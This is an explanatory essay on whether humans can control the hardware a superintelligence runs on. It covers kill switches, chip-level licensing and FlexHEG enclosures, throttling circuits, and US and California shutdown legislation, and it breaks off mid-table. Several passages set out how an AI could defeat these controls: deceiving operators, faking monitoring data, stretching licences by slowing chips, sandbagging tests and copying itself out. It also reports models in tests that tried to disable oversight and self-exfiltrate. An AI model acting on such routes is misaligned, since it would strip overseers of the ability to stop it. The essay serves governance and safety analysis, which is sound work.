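# Substrate control: whether humans can govern the hardware a superintelligence runs on

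## What controlling the hardware under an AI would mean

An AI system is software, so it needs chips to run. The chips that run a large model need memory, cooling, network cables, a building and a lot of electricity, and people make, own and operate all of these things. Substrate control means governing an AI by controlling this physical base. This is easy with an ordinary program, because the operator can switch off the server. It may not be easy with a superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every domain, including engineering, persuasion and strategy.

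"Substrate control" is not a settled term. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "substrate" for compute, the processing power behind AI. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) arranges the possible controls over an AI in ten layers, from physical hardware up to government policy, and treats each layer as the substrate of those above it. Most of the discussion uses other terms. Philosophers write about capability control. Policy researchers write about compute governance, the use of chips and data centres to influence whoever builds and deploys AI. Theorists who write about off-switches study when a machine with goals of its own would let people turn it off. Politicians talk about kill switches, and some now want to require them by law. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses that term for anything from blocking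 one internet address to disconnecting a whole data centre.

Discussions of hardware control address different threats. Compute governance has mostly been about companies and states that might misuse chips, while kill-switch proposals are about accidents and runaway software. Philosophers started from the case of a machine smarter than the people controlling it.

Alan Turing briefly raised the idea of controlling intelligent machines through their power supply in "Can Digital Computers Think?", a BBC radio talk given on 15 May 1951. It was one of five talks by British computing pioneers that Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, examines from the surviving transcripts. Turing supposed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. Even if people could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments",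 he thought the human species should feel greatly humbled. The remark fitted the machines of the day, which were few and hard to keep running. Three weeks later, Maurice Wilkes told listeners to the same series that they could count the world's working electronic computers on the fingers of one hand. Wilkes's own machine had typically broken down every few minutes in its early days.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its usual modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which divides the ways of making a superintelligence safe into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what the system can do. Its operators might isolate it from the outside world, restrict its computing power, or set tripwires that shut it down at the first suspicious sign. Motivation selection shapes what the system wants, so that it would do no harm even if it were free to. Substrate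 control is a form of capability control, which Bostrom thought could at best contain a system temporarily while its makers got its motives right.

### What would count as control

Substrate control means being able to locate, observe, limit and stop an AI system. Locating it means knowing which machines hold its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and which are running them. Observing it means seeing what those machines are doing. Limiting it could mean capping the number of chips it gets or cutting a server's outside connections. The four abilities depend on one another, since people can't cut the power to machines they haven't located. The physicist Anthony Aguirre requires more than this in his account of human control, which has five conditions.

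The control also has to be reliable, which accounts for most of the difficulty. Emergency shutdown is old and well understood. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants have standard systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. Unlike a refinery, a superintelligence could study its shutdown mechanism or try to persuade the operator not to use it, so reliable control has to work even when the system tries to defeat it.

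Safeguards against a capable AI can't be assumed to fail independently, because, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), the AI can cause the failures itself. It can persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data so that nobody thinks anything is wrong. Suppose a company has four safeguards and each fails one time in a hundred. All four would fail together only once in a hundred million times if the failures were independent, but a capable AI would be working to make them all fail at once.

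Control also has to last as long as people need it. An hour may be enough to deal with a crashed program. But if a superintelligence's weights are still stored somewhere, or someone else could train the same system again, people may need control for decades, through changes of government and several generations of hardware.

### The layers of the substrate

The substrate has seven layers: factory, chip, firmware, server, network, building and power. No single party controls them all.

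The supply of advanced AI chips depends on very few firms. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print circuits on the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes 90 per cent of those chips, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need, and all three had effectively sold out of it, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI. These firms, with the governments that license their exports, largely decide how many new AI chips are made and who may buy them, but they have much less control over chips already sold.

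A designer such as Nvidia, Google or AMD decides what the chip can do. The designer also writes the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip, and typically signs it cryptographically so that the chip will not load a forged version. The machine's operator installs the updates. Outsiders may depend on firmware to learn what a chip is doing. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption, and one could adapt them to meter how much computing a customer does. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges this the weakest of three metering designs against a hostile user, because the counters were designed for debugging and are open to anyone who can reach the firmware interfaces.

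A few cloud companies own most of the servers that hold AI chips. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the best-known AI developers rent their compute. OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Such a developer knows its model best and can shut it down in software and revoke its accounts, but the cloud company's staff would have to physically disconnect the servers.

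The operator runs the network inside a data centre. To cut the building off against the operator's will, someone would have to reach the companies that carry its traffic, the exchanges where networks meet and, in shared buildings, the landlord. Colgan and colleagues point out that a single missed path is a problem.

More than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate that they account for roughly 27 per cent of deployed AI compute, so most of the world's AI chips are elsewhere. Compute is more concentrated by country. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. One government's law therefore covers much of this compute, but more than a quarter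 is in other countries.

The utility and grid operator that supply a data centre's electricity can disconnect it, but the data centre has its own backup generators and batteries to keep it running when the grid fails. There is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), because a powerful system runs across many computers, which may have different owners.

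### Training a model and running it

Developers use this hardware to train models and to run them. Training a model means passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights until it performs well. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished weights to compute an answer from an input.

Training the largest AI models takes so much arithmetic that it requires a large computing facility. The highest estimate on record, from Our World in Data, is about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An H100 chip can perform at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need about 30,000 years. A hundred thousand of them, running without a pause, would need between three and four months.

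But all that work produces a file, and running one copy of it takes far fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a copy needs perhaps a few dozen, though the figure for a current model may well be higher. Developers still devote huge fleets to inference because they serve so many users at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and training. It puts OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At a few dozen chips per copy, a fleet that size could run tens of thousands of copies.

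Governing the sites that can train a superintelligence might prevent one from existing. Once the weights exist, people have to govern every site that could run them, and Colgan and colleagues observe that those sites are more numerous, smaller and less visible. A lone copy on a few racks would get much less done than many copies, but it would keep the system in existence, and a search that covered only the giant data centres could miss it.

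### Detectable, excludable, quantifiable

Sastry and colleagues identify three properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms, and add that the concentrated supply chain strengthens all three.

Large computing clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and only about 140 sites worldwide were on the scale of 100 megawatts in 2023. Sites that large need permits and power lines, and most show up on satellite images. An owner could still put one underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal what is running in it. Software can help identify the work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten types of model, from signals such as power use and network traffic. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically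 tested how the classifiers would do against someone who disguised the work on purpose.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Capacity that one user is using is also unavailable to anyone else. Information has neither property. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, for example, and failed. Model weights are information too, so the chips are excludable but the model is not. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that hackers might break in and use someone's compute, but argue that the owner can easily expel them after detecting the intrusion. That seems fair for human hackers, but with a superintelligence the argument depends almost entirely on whether the owner can detect the intrusion.

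Finally, compute can be measured. Inspectors can count the chips, look up their speed and calculate how many operations they could do in a given time. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the 20,000-chip cluster can do at most about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is a sixth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so the owner cannot have trained a model with that much compute there in that time. Inspectors can calculate this upper bound without seeing the owner's code or trusting the owner's word, as long as they count the chips correctly. However, the number of operations doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, so a compute limit that was safe one year may not be safe a few years later.

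### Why the problem is unsolved

Security engineers normally begin with a threat model, which specifies the attackers a safeguard is meant to withstand, and then have people attack the safeguard. Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms considers only commercial actors, well-resourced groups and nation states as adversaries, which is sensible if the aim is to enforce a treaty between humans. But nobody has tested any safeguard against an adversary more capable than the people who designed it. A full test isn't possible until such an adversary exists, and by then a failure could be irreparable. Until then, researchers can only use stand-ins, such as human attackers and today's models, and they disagree about how far those results would apply to a more capable adversary.

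There are roughly six views on controlling the hardware. Some people think a well-prepared shutdown is enough. Others think control must be built into the chips, and a stricter group thinks only mathematical proofs can constrain a superintelligence. Some want to limit the hardware before a superintelligence exists, some believe lasting control is impossible, and some think the system's motives matter more than the ability to shut it down. Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions: whether people can find and stop a running system in time, whether they can verify that hardware is secure against a system more capable than they are, and whether they will shut the system down when they need to and can keep the ability to do so.

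## The view that a prepared shutdown is enough

The simplest view is that people can stop any AI if they prepare for it, because it can't run without electricity, machines and connections that they control. A model that loses power stops computing at once, however intelligent it is, and the weights on the disks do nothing until somebody runs them again. Backup generators only delay this, since people deliver the fuel. People also replace failed chips and repair the cooling. Operators would need to interrupt only one of these supplies at each site, so an AI that resisted shutdown would have to protect them all.

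This argument is very strong for an AI in a known place. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", because "You literally unplug a cable." A software defence doesn't change that. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion article against such switches, opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. That might defeat a shutdown command sent over the network, but it wouldn't stop someone from unplugging the servers.

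The US government has also shown that it can take a model out of use. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off Anthropic's new models temporarily in about June 2026. This is a legal precedent, but it is weak evidence that the government has the technical means to shut down a model that resists, because the department was dealing with a company.

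Vermeer thinks local cutoffs could have been enough for the incidents so far, as long as the defenders knew where the system was running. He calls a global cutoff "an almost impossible thing to do". People would have to reach every machine that held a copy, regardless of owner or country, and many of those machines would be doing other work people needed. Vermeer has also explored using "hunter/killer" AI agents to track down and disrupt a rogue system, but people would then have to trust those agents. So the case for a prepared shutdown is convincing while the AI is confined to machines its operators know about, but much less convincing once it has spread beyond them.

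### A signal that keeps the machines running

Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a way to stop machines even if nobody has found them. Each data-centre chip would need to receive a message from "the authorities" every minute, and would stop working if the message didn't come. This is a dead man's switch, like the pedal on some trains that the driver must keep pressing to stop the train from braking.

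An AI can survive an ordinary stop command by blocking the message, or by having a copy on a machine that the message never reaches. Blocking a keep-alive signal would instead stop the AI's own chip. To stay running, the AI would have to forge the signal, alter the chip so that it no longer checks for it, or get the authorities to keep sending it. The authorities could stop a copy within about a minute by withholding the signal, even if they never learned where the copy was.

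This design has some serious drawbacks. It would not stop chips that lack the mechanism, including those already in use unless someone could retrofit them. If every chip gets the same signal, withholding it also halts everything else those chips do, from medical research to fraud detection at banks. The authorities could instead send each chip its own signal and withhold only some of them, but then they would need to know which chips the AI was using, which is the problem the design was meant to avoid. A network fault or an attack on the sender could stop a large share of the world's AI computing within a minute. Allowing a day between signals would make such accidents rarer, but it could also let a rogue AI run for up to a day longer. Nitzberg himself says an AI kill switch is currently more an aspiration than a reality.

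### Where people can cut an AI off

Operators have many options short of cutting a building's power. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort kill switches into intervention levels, running from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which an AI acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control of the switch, who may not be the AI's developer. Each also has narrow cuts and broad ones. The main possibilities look roughly like this:

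| Level | Who can act | Narrow cut | Broad cut | What else may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | The data-centre operator, often a cloud company; for a whole site, also the electricity utility | One chip | An entire data centre | Other customers' work on the same machines |
| Network | The data centre's network staff and outside internet providers | One internet address | Connections between many addresses | Other people and services that use those addresses |
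| Access to the model | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | One user's account | All outside access | Every business that depends on the model |
| Agent software, which lets a model use tools and act | The company that runs the agent | One request or session | All of a company's agents | Tasks that the agents leave half done |

Companies already sell switches for the last of these levels. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. Axios reports that it blocks the credentials an agent needs to get anything done, and that MuleSoft promises the order to halt will hold even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for an agent that can act only through credentials the product manages, but the switch would not stop an agent that had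 stolen others.

Operators also have options short of shutting down the whole data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on interconnect, the fast links between chips, alongside kill switches on the chips. A large model has to spread its work across many chips, so slowing those links could cripple it while smaller jobs on single chips carried on. The paper also proposes classifying a data centre's work from external measurements, which could help an operator decide what to cut.

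The best switch to use depends on the incident. If a person is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that its provider could block the person's internet address or restrict access to the model. If an agent has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge, people may need to use several broader switches at once, and the owners of those switches may need to coordinate more. An escaped superintelligence would be an extreme version of the second case, because people would need the broadest switches, held by the most owners, when they knew least about what was happening.

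Whoever orders a shutdown has to know where the incident is coming from, which cut would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that cut and how to reach them, and how to check that the cut worked. Preparing a shutdown largely means settling these things beforehand. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". A well-placed switch is of little use if the cloud company's night staff don't know whether to obey the person who phones to order the shutdown.

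### The comparison with a refinery

The industrial systems that Feldgoise and colleagues offer as a precedent are a good model for much of this. In a refinery, sensors measure quantities such as pressure and temperature, and a controller closes valves or cuts the fuel supply if a reading crosses a limit. Engineers usually keep this equipment separate from the plant's everyday controls so that one fault doesn't disable both, and they design many valves to move to the safe position when they lose power. They also estimate how often the system will fail when needed. One common high rating allows no more than one failure in a thousand such occasions.

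That figure makes sense because valves and sensors fail for reasons unrelated to the test. A corroded valve sticks whether or not an inspector is watching. Unlike a refinery, a capable AI might plan against its operators, obeying every practice shutdown and resisting the real one, so a thousand successful drills would not justify the same confidence. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, points out in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced models in controlled tests have already tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown.

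The comparison fails in other ways too. A pressure gauge measures something closely tied to the danger, but engineers have no equivalent gauge for an AI's intentions, and an AI could behave well wherever it expected them to look. A refinery also can't copy itself to another site, as an AI might. Stopping a refinery usually makes it safe, but stopping an AI that hospitals or power companies rely on can itself cause harm.

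Some of the refinery's engineering still carries over to AI. Operators can keep the shutdown equipment separate from the systems the AI can reach, and Nitzberg's signal follows the principle that a machine should stop when it loses contact. These measures would make resistance harder, but they don't provide the failure rate that makes the refinery's system trustworthy.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

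On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require a shutdown capability. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the Act if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, took at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. On a plain reading, a laboratory that kept its most powerful model for its own use would have no duties for it, because the laboratory would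 neither offer the model to anyone nor earn revenue from it directly. This gap matters because a superintelligence might well exist inside a laboratory before anyone sold access to it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close the gap, since the Act would require the Secretary to update the definitions of both the systems and the companies covered by rule every year.

A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

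- stop the system's inference;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the system, reducing its compute, disabling one capability or moving a service that depends on it to an earlier version. Without such options, an official may do nothing rather than disrupt critical infrastructure.

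The Secretary could order a shutdown, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The other kinds require no harm: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss-of-control scenario. An order could therefore come before a disaster if somebody noticed the warning signs, but nobody would know to report a system that successfully concealed its abilities.

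The definition of loss of control covers any scenario in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a shutdown mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarises the definition as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but it doesn't require the action to be risky. Read literally, it could cover some ordinary malfunctions, though the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

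The bill does not count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office nevertheless presents the bill as a response to that breach. The office's lawyers could argue that an incident no longer counts as testing once the agent gets out, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text than during an emergency.

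After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and the system's records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit, remote data or on-site inspection. Preserving the weights helps investigators, but if someone stole them, the system could run again. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the company defied the order, it could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. At that rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue for a company with only the minimum $500 million, but a much richer company could keep defying the order for far longer.

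### Other proposals, and where they stand

As of early December 2026, none of the American proposals is law. Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917, is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress arrives in January. If that fails, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may then be better, because House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November. Broadband Breakfast notes that this puts him in the leadership that will set the House's agenda.

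Feldgoise and colleagues count two other federal bills among the recent kill-switch proposals. One is from Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and the other is Senate bill 5417, which appears to be the AI Emergency Button Act of Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate in September to advance the Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Senator Rand Paul objected. Bolt's *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* (2026), which sides with Paul, reports that he cited the risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. The bill could still go through the ordinary process.

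California has worked out more of the details, though it has no shutdown law either. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that included a kill-switch requirement in 2024. His executive order of 18 September 2026 told two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how the state could require a kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting proposals would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This power would apply when a company refused to contain its own system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

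California's proposals are stricter than Lieu and Moran's federal bill in two useful ways. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, while the federal bill would only require them to maintain the ability. They would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours. The federal bill would allow 15 days, which is a very long time for software that can copy itself in minutes or hours. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills to enact the proposals. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

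Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on AI oversight, would stop states from adding obligations on audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law would. The British government, meanwhile, has refused to adopt a kill switch.

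### Ordering a shutdown and carrying it out

These measures are all much clearer about who may order a stop than about how anyone would carry it out. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, goes further and objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. This seems too harsh on Lieu and Moran's bill, which names the official and defines the incidents. But the objection is right about what gets shut off, because the bill requires companies to be able to "shut down such technology" without specifying whether that means closing accounts, stopping servers or finding every copy.

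The department would publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. These would be due 180 days after the bill became law, but the rule requiring a shutdown switch would be due after 90, so companies might have to build the switch three months before the government advised them how. The bill requires an audit only after an order, so a company's switch might not be fully tested until a real emergency.

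A shutdown order would also go to only one company. If that company rented its servers, another firm's staff might have to disconnect them, and a firm that only leases out chips may not meet the bill's definition of a covered company. If a copy of the system had escaped to stolen or foreign machines, there would be no responsible company to receive an order.

The sponsors argue that the legal gap should be closed first. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models, and says the government needs clear authority and a clear process. Moran calls for "achievable policy". Leaving the engineering to rules that the department can revise makes sense, since a method written into a statute in 2026 could soon be out of date. Some supporters don't regard the bill as sufficient for superintelligence. Connor Leahy of ControlAI,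 a group that campaigns on extinction risk, welcomes it as a step but says that more work is needed on that danger.

For a model running on its developer's own servers, the sponsors are largely right. The cutoff itself is easy, but no one has the duty to prepare it and the authority to order it. Vermeer doubts, though, that companies have much incentive to use a switch even when they have one. For a system that can leave those servers, the hard part is finding a way to shut it down. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of Newsom's advisers, lists whether a model "can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance. California's demonstrations would at least expose a missing contact, an untrained shift or a forgotten server, but they would use a model that,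 as far as anyone could tell, was not trying to stay on.

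## The view that control must be built into the chips

Some engineers want AI chips that stop by default and run only while they keep receiving permission, because a shutdown order does nothing if it never reaches the machine. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is physically shielded, offline and in an unknown location. Nitzberg's minute-by-minute signal also relies on chips that stop by default, and hardware researchers have worked out in some detail how to build them.

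Controls built into the chips would help in the case where a prepared shutdown fails because a copy of the system is running on machines that nobody has found. But the strongest designs have to go into the chip at the factory, so people have to act years before they need the protection.

### The embedded off-switch

Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block does a simple job that the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or routing packets of data, and does it only while it has some usage allowance left. The cycle goes like this:

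1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero, so the chip can't do useful work.
2. Each block generates a random number from electrical noise.
3. The chip sends these numbers to an authoriser, probably by way of the chip's owner. The authoriser might be a national regulator or a group of governments.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each number with a secret key.
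5. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. It also checks that the licence is for the number it has just generated.
6. If both checks succeed, the block's allowance rises by a set amount.
7. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block's logic halts, and the chip's calculations go wrong until a new licence arrives.

The block holds only the public key, so an attacker who scanned the chip would find no secret to steal.

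The blocks take up very little room. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attackers who infer what a circuit is doing from its power use or timing. That may be right, but blocks five times as large would still use only 2.5 per cent of the chip's transistors.

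The random numbers stop anyone from using a licence twice. An attacker who had recorded every past licence could reuse one only if a block happened to generate the same number again. Petrie supposes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years, which makes 3.65 trillion past licences. (Petrie gives 36 trillion, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, but the error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion.) The numbers are 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the chance that a new one matches any past licence is about 1 in 10²⁶. If an attacker could make a block generate a million new numbers a second, a match would take about three trillion years on average.

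An attacker could target the circuits instead. Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need only one way in. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this advantage, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic they control. A well-equipped laboratory can edit a chip's wiring with a focused ion beam, but the common machines are too coarse for the most advanced chips, and each chip would need thousands of edits. A sudden change in voltage can make a circuit skip a security check, but it would have to work on thousands of separate blocks, which could run their checks at random times.

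All this would make unlocking chips slow and expensive. That suits the threat Petrie mainly has in mind, a secret project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. It is less reassuring against a superintelligence, since one copy might need only a few dozen chips. If unlocking each chip cost a million dollars, the project could afford only a thousand. Petrie's design would have met its goal, but a thousand chips might run many copies.

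Thousands of blocks also don't help if they all share a flaw. If someone stole the authoriser's key or broke the signature algorithm, every block would accept forged licences. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip, some using other algorithms and some using no cryptography. Nobody can be sure, though, that any of them would hold against a superintelligence.

In the version without cryptography, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must supply 50 that the block picks at random. Petrie calculates that five years of licences would reveal at most half the bits. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 requested bits, which would take about a year at one guess a second. That estimate seems too optimistic, because if the block picked a new set of 50 after each wrong guess, it would sometimes pick mostly bits the attacker already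 knew, and the attacker could expect to forge a licence within weeks.

For loss of control, the biggest gap in the basic design is that a licence lets a chip run whatever the workload. If a superintelligence took over its developer's data centre and nobody noticed, the developer would keep requesting licences and the authoriser would keep granting them. If the authoriser became suspicious and stopped, the chips would still run until they had used up their allowances. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't halt legitimate work. The superintelligence could stretch this further by slowing the chips down, because the allowance counts operations, not hours. A chip working at a tenth of its normal rate would take ten days to use up one day's allowance.

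Each renewal also sends about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data out of the chip. Petrie notes that this may worry operators who keep a data centre disconnected from the internet. They would have good reason to worry if they were trying to isolate a dangerous AI, because they couldn't easily tell random numbers from an encrypted message.

### FlexHEG

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious proposal called FlexHEG. Each AI chip, or a group of chips, would be sealed in an enclosure with a small guarantee processor that can examine the chip's work. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can read everything that goes in or out, encrypt it, and sign statements about it. If anyone breaks into the enclosure, sensors make the processor wipe its secret keys. The owner or a regulator could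 also have the processor ruin the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

The guarantee processor can be set up only to report. It then issues signed receipts for its chip's work, which other guarantee processors can combine. If three chips helped train a model, each receipt would show how many operations its chip did, and the combined receipt might reveal only that the total was below an agreed limit. A developer could prove it had kept to the limit without disclosing how it built the model. Governments that distrust each other could use such receipts to check an agreement.

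It can also be set up to restrict how the chips are used. It might stop a training run that exceeds a certain amount of compute, or one whose model doesn't pass regular tests. It might also require a licence for large training runs, or for any work at all, in which case it becomes an off-switch much like Petrie's.

FlexHEG's guarantee processors could also encrypt a model's weights so that only certain other FlexHEG devices could decrypt them. A superintelligence that stole its own weights could not then run the copy on ordinary chips. This may be more valuable than the off-switch, because it could make searching for hidden copies unnecessary. But the encryption would work only if nobody had ever made an unencrypted copy, and it wouldn't stop the system from explaining to someone outside how to build another like it.

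The guarantee processor can't determine what a calculation is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for weaknesses in a computer system. The calculation is the same whether the aim is to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. The tests can also mislead, because a developer can train a model to do badly on them, and a capable model might do badly on purpose. So FlexHEG could be good at enforcing limits on quantities, such as the number of chips or operations, but much worse at detecting a system that was working against its operators.

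### Where each design is weak

The FlexHEG enclosure has to withstand attackers who own the chip and can take their time. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for security hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think nation states can probably break the best enclosures available, but can't say what it would cost per device. AI chips are also unusually hard to enclose, because one can give off 1,200 watts of heat and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through the enclosure wall. Enclosing a whole rack would be easier, but an attacker who broke in would get dozens of chips, and engineers would have to open the enclosure whenever something inside failed.

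Ansari compares the two designs. FlexHEG is easier to harden because its designers can concentrate on one perimeter, but its guarantee processor is a single point of failure. The embedded blocks avoid this weakness, but they are tiny and lie exposed across the chip. Ansari also regards the overhead of passing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor as an open question. For the encryption alone, Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 would use about 3 per cent of its computing power to encrypt traffic with neighbouring chips and about 11 per cent to encrypt traffic with its own memory.

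These comparisons mostly assume a human attacker with a laboratory. A rogue AI would at first have to rely on software, persuasion and stolen keys, unless it could get people or robots to do the physical work. That seems to favour the embedded blocks, which are fixed circuits with no software to hack. FlexHEG depends on a programmable processor whose rules people can update, perhaps every three months, so anyone who could forge an update could change the rules. But nobody can repair a flaw in a fixed circuit after the chip has left the factory. A chip could have both, with embedded blocks inside a sealed enclosure, so an attacker would have to defeat two different mechanisms.

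### Slowing the chip down

Stopping a chip also stops any harmless work it is doing, so the people in charge may hesitate to do it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, describe circuits that would slow AI work on a running chip and leave most other work alone. The circuits would do this by restricting the chip's memory. All the chip's cores share a store of fast memory called the L2 cache. Each core also has a smaller store of its own, which is called shared memory even though it belongs to one core. The circuits could shrink the L2 cache, delay it, limit how often it responds, or limit how much of its own memory a core can reach at once.

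These results, published in July 2026, come from a detailed simulation of an Nvidia A100 chip. Nobody has yet built the circuits into a real one. A language model works in two phases, first reading the whole prompt and then writing its answer piece by piece, and the restrictions affect the phases very differently:

| Restriction, at its most severe | Loss of speed when reading the prompt | Loss of speed when writing the answer |
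|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to an eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay made eight times longer | 3% | 80% |
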